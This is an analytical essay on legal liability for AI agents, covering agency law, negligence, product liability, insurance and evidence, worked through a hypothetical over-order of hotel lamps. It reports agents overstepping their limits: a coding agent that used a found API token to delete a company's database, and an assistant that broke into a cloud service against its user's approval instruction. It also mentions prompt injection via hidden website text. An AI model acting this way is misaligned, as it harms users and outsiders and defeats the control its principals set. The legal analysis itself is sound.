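Agency law covers people who act for others. A company must honour a deal that its employee made if it authorised the employee to make the deal (actual authority) or led the other side to believe that it had (apparent authority). *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) points out that a language model has no legal personality and cannot consent to act for anyone, so it does not meet agency law's basic conditions. The Restatement (Third) of Agency, an influential summary of American law, treats a program as an instrument of the person using it.

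Treating an AI agent as a tool rather than an employee mostly works against companies. An employer can sometimes avoid liability by showing that an employee was acting on private business, but this defence isn't available for a tool, which has no business of its own. A company can also sue a disloyal employee, but an AI agent owes no duty of loyalty, so a company whose agent favours the wrong supplier has to look for a person or another company to sue.

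The comparison with a tool also has limits, because an agent can make choices, such as which supplier to use. In *Governing AI Agents* (2025), the legal scholar Noam Kolt uses agency law and the economics of delegation to identify what can go wrong. An agent may have information its principal lacks, use its discretion badly, serve someone else's interests or pass work to other agents. Employers manage these problems in human workers through pay, supervision and the threat of punishment. Kolt argues that these methods may fail with AI agents, which do not respond to pay as people do and can act too fast for anyone to supervise. He proposes new rules that would make agents' conduct more visible and assign liability for it.

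Kolt's approach is more useful for finding problems than for deciding a lawsuit. But courts could borrow parts of agency law without calling the software an agent. For instance, apparent authority offers a sensible way to decide whether a seller who knows that a buyer's software has a spending limit can enforce a larger order.

### An order for 1,000 lamps

Suppose a manager at an American hotel tells the hotel's AI purchasing agent to order 100 bedside lamps at $20 each, and the agent orders 1,000. The seller's system accepts the order and the seller ships the lamps. The hotel is willing to pay for 100 but wants someone else to pay the remaining $18,000. It bought the agent from a vendor, which uses another company's model.

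**Authority.** The hotel set up the agent, gave it a credential and let it place orders, so the seller can probably hold the hotel to the order for all 1,000 lamps. The manager's instruction doesn't protect the hotel, because the seller never saw it. A limit that the seller could check would protect it better. If the agent's token capped purchases at $5,000, a $20,000 order would clearly show the seller that the agent had exceeded its authority, and a seller that shipped anyway would probably bear the loss on the excess.

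American courts may release a party from a contract it made by mistake if the other side knew or had reason to know of the mistake. If a salesperson had known that the hotel had only 80 rooms, the hotel would have a good case. But the seller's software accepted the order, and nobody at the company looked at it.

IMDA's *Legal Responsibility for AI Agents* (2026), a discussion paper from Singapore, describes a dispute of this kind, *Quoine v B2C2* (2020). The cryptocurrency exchange Quoine lost access to outside prices because it had failed to update security credentials. B2C2's trading program then sold Ethereum for Bitcoin at about 250 times the market rate. The majority of the court upheld the trades because B2C2's programmer had not known of any mistake when writing the program. The dissenting judge would have asked whether a reasonable trader who knew the circumstances would have recognised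 an obvious error.

Both tests have drawbacks for AI agents. A test based on what the programmer had in mind is hard to apply because the programmer may never have considered the agent's choice, and a test of what is reasonable makes contracts less certain. The hotel would probably lose under either test, since an order for 1,000 lamps at the normal price looks much less like an error than a price 250 times too high. UETA lets an individual undo some mistakes made while dealing with another party's electronic agent, but here the hotel's own agent made the error.

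**Negligence.** The hotel could argue that the vendor was careless in designing an agent that doesn't check quantities. The vendor would struggle to argue that the error was unforeseeable. IMDA explains that a defendant generally needs to have foreseen only the type of harm, not how it would happen, and ordering too much is an obvious risk with a purchasing agent. However, when two companies have a contract, American courts often reject negligence claims for purely financial losses and let the contract decide who bears them. The vendor would also point out that the hotel had set no spending limit. The hotel probably bears the loss.

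**Vendor contract terms.** Dickinson Wright reports that one of the biggest AI providers has updated its terms to make business customers "solely responsible" for its AI's mistakes. A hotel that accepted similar terms would recover little or nothing from its vendor. It could instead have protected itself in its contract with the seller its agent buys from. IMDA gives the example of a company that reviews its agents' purchases once a week and keeps the right to reverse them within that week.

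Under product liability law, the makers of a defective product can be liable without proof that they were careless. But these rules mainly cover injuries and property damage, not the cost of 900 unwanted lamps, so the hotel would probably bear the loss here too.

The hotel can reduce its loss by returning or reselling the lamps. It also had the cheapest way to avoid the loss, which was to set a spending limit in software that the agent could not change.

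### What the newer laws change

California's AB 316 has been in force since 1 January 2026. It applies to anyone who developed, modified or used AI that allegedly caused harm, and bars them from arguing in their defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The claimant still has to prove the case, and the defendant can dispute that the AI caused the harm, argue that the harm was unforeseeable or blame other parties.

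AB 316 would probably have defeated Air Canada's argument about its chatbot. It wouldn't help a court divide a loss among a hotel, a vendor and a model developer, because it stops them from blaming the software but not each other.

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which replaces a 1985 law, makes larger changes. It applies to products placed on the EU market after 9 December 2026 and takes effect through member states' national laws. It expressly treats software as a product, even when it runs in the cloud. Free and open-source software is exempt if nobody develops or supplies it commercially. OpenClaw's maintainers might therefore escape liability where a company selling a product built on OpenClaw would not.

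A claimant must prove a defect, damage and a link between them. A product is defective if it does not provide the safety that people are entitled to expect. Blycha and colleagues note that courts must consider foreseeable use, the product's ability to keep learning after its release, and cybersecurity requirements that bear on safety. If an attacker uses prompt injection to exploit a defect, the attacker's part in the damage does not reduce what the manufacturer owes the victim. The manufacturer also cannot exclude its liability by contract.

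The directive also lets someone with a plausible claim ask a court to order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence. If the manufacturer fails to disclose it, the court must presume a defect. The court must also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove and the claimant shows that it is likely. The manufacturer can try to rebut these presumptions.

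But only individuals can claim under the directive, and only for death, injury, damage to property or loss of data. It excludes property used exclusively for work, and data used for work. *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi* (Brinsa, 2026) describes an April 2026 incident at PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses. A coding agent found an API token in an unrelated file and used it to delete the storage volume that held the company's main database. An EU company with the same loss could not claim, but a family could if an agent destroyed their photos.

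The directive also would not cover the €2,000 that Ruth's employer might lose to a doctored invoice. Agents with credentials often cause purely financial losses like this one, so the directive will probably help fewer of the people they harm than its broad definition of a product suggests.

The AI Liability Directive, which the European Commission proposed in 2022, might have filled part of this gap. It covered fault-based claims and would sometimes have let courts presume that the defendant's fault caused the AI system's output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it was withdrawing the proposal. European claims for financial loss therefore still depend mainly on contracts and on each country's general liability law.

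### Who should pay

One reason to make the deployer pay is that the victim can usually identify the business that used an agent but may know nothing about its suppliers. The deployer also chose the task, granted the credentials and hoped to profit. *The Agent Economy* (2026), a proposal for agents that trade through a blockchain, objects that deployers facing full liability would keep tight control of their agents. Tight control seems more like an advantage than a drawback when an agent can spend money.

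A better objection is that an agent's users often cannot correct its behaviour. IMDA's paper gives the hypothetical case of Alice, who tells her assistant to ask before any high-impact action. It is supposed to book a popular class at midnight, but the cloud service that stores her details is down. The assistant breaks into the service to get them and exposes other customers' data. According to its recorded reasoning, it would normally consult Alice, but she is asleep and the class may fill up. It is hard to see what more a non-technical user should have done.

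A developer, by contrast, can correct a flaw once for all its customers, has better evidence about the model, and usually has more power over the contract. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *AI LEAD Act*, which Congress has not passed, would make developers liable for harm to businesses and consumers. It has separate rules for deployers and would restrict unfair limits on liability. A newer bill, the AI Agent Accountability Act, would expose the builders and operators of agents to civil and criminal liability when their agents hack into systems.

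But a developer cannot see that a hotel has given its agent an unlimited account, and the hotel has less reason to set a limit if the developer always pays. Some members of IMDA's working group also feared that liability without fault would treat careful and careless companies alike. Others replied that even careful companies release agents knowing the agents can behave unpredictably. Some of the group's members work for OpenAI, Google and Meta, though they took part in a personal capacity.

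IMDA's paper favours dividing responsibility mainly according to each company's control, information and closeness to the user. In the case of the lamps, the hotel would be responsible for the missing spending limit, the vendor for the lack of a confirmation screen and the model developer for the model's error in turning 100 into 1,000. This gives each company a reason to fix what it can. But an $18,000 claim is too small to justify paying experts to examine three companies' software. The working group considered making one company compensate the victim first and then recover money from the others, which would spare the victim most of that expense.

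Compulsory insurance could ensure that victims are paid even if the responsible company has no money, as it does for car accidents. Insurers could also charge less for agents with spending limits and good records. *The Agent Economy* proposes relying on deployers at first and gradually adding insurance and cryptocurrency deposits, though a deposit covers losses only up to its value.

Insurers may be reluctant to cover agents. They have few past claims to base prices on, and a flaw in one popular model could produce thousands of claims at once. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked American regulators for permission to exclude AI-related claims. Since January 2026, insurers have been able to add standard exclusions for generative AI, written by the insurance data company Verisk, to general business liability policies. Specialist insurers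 such as AIUC do cover agents. But if the law required insurance that few companies would sell, small businesses might be unable to use agents.

When an agent harms outsiders, the most workable rule is probably that the deployer pays first and can then recover from its suppliers, regardless of the suppliers' standard terms. Insurance could become compulsory for riskier uses once insurers have enough data. American legislators have not settled even simpler cases. Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) notes that S. 5051, a Senate bill on consumer agents, would have NIST identify protocols for verifying agents and their actions. The firm says it is still an open question who pays when an agent told to "book a good hotel" picks one that costs much more than its user expected.

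### What the records decide

Moffatt won partly because of a screenshot of the chatbot's answer. Air Canada could have supplied evidence about its fares but did not, so the tribunal assumed that the evidence would not have helped the airline. In a dispute about an agent's action, one entry in a log can change who loses. The hotel's case could turn out in several ways:

| What the records show | Who probably pays for the extra 900 lamps |
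|---|---|
| The manager asked for 100, the agent ordered 1,000 and the seller saw no limit | The hotel |
| The manager typed 1,000 by mistake | The hotel, with no claim against its vendor |
| The agent's token had a $5,000 limit, which the seller's system ignored | The seller |
| The agent ordered 100, and the seller's system recorded 1,000 | The seller |
| Hidden text on the seller's website told agents to multiply orders by ten | The seller |
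| A thief placed the order with the hotel's API key | Uncertain, though the seller must show that the order was the hotel's act |

If the hotel's agents and employees all share one API key, the hotel may not be able to tell an agent's mistake from a theft in its records. It also needs a record of the manager's original instruction if it wants to blame the vendor.

*Acting with AI* (2026), a paper on harm caused by agents, applies similar reasoning to an agent that arranges meetings at Davos and commits its user to a five-figure sponsorship. A court would examine the user's instruction, the agent's messages, the negotiations, any approvals and the on-screen warnings. If the user never approved the payment, the developer, tool provider or deployer might be liable under the paper's approach for allowing such a commitment without a spending cap or confirmation step. The organiser might still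 argue that the contract binds the user, who would then have to recover the money from one of those companies.

An agent's own explanation is weaker evidence. Alice's assistant recorded why it did not wake her, and that explanation suggests that a better-worded instruction might not have stopped it. However, IMDA warns that such reasoning may not be accurate.

Blycha and colleagues point out that current protocols can show that a system authorised an agent, but not whether the person who approved this had the legal power to do so. They propose a register that ties every agent to a legally responsible person or company. Within a single business, employment contracts and spending policies can already supply much of the evidence of a person's authority. A register would be more useful to outsiders, such as a cloud provider that knows that an agent has broken in but not whose it is.

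Victims often have the least access to the evidence. The cloud provider in Alice's case has its own server logs, but other companies hold the records of her instructions and the model's output. IMDA's group suggested record-keeping duties and legal presumptions to help such claimants. Without this help, obtaining the records could cost more than the loss, and the victim might never sue.
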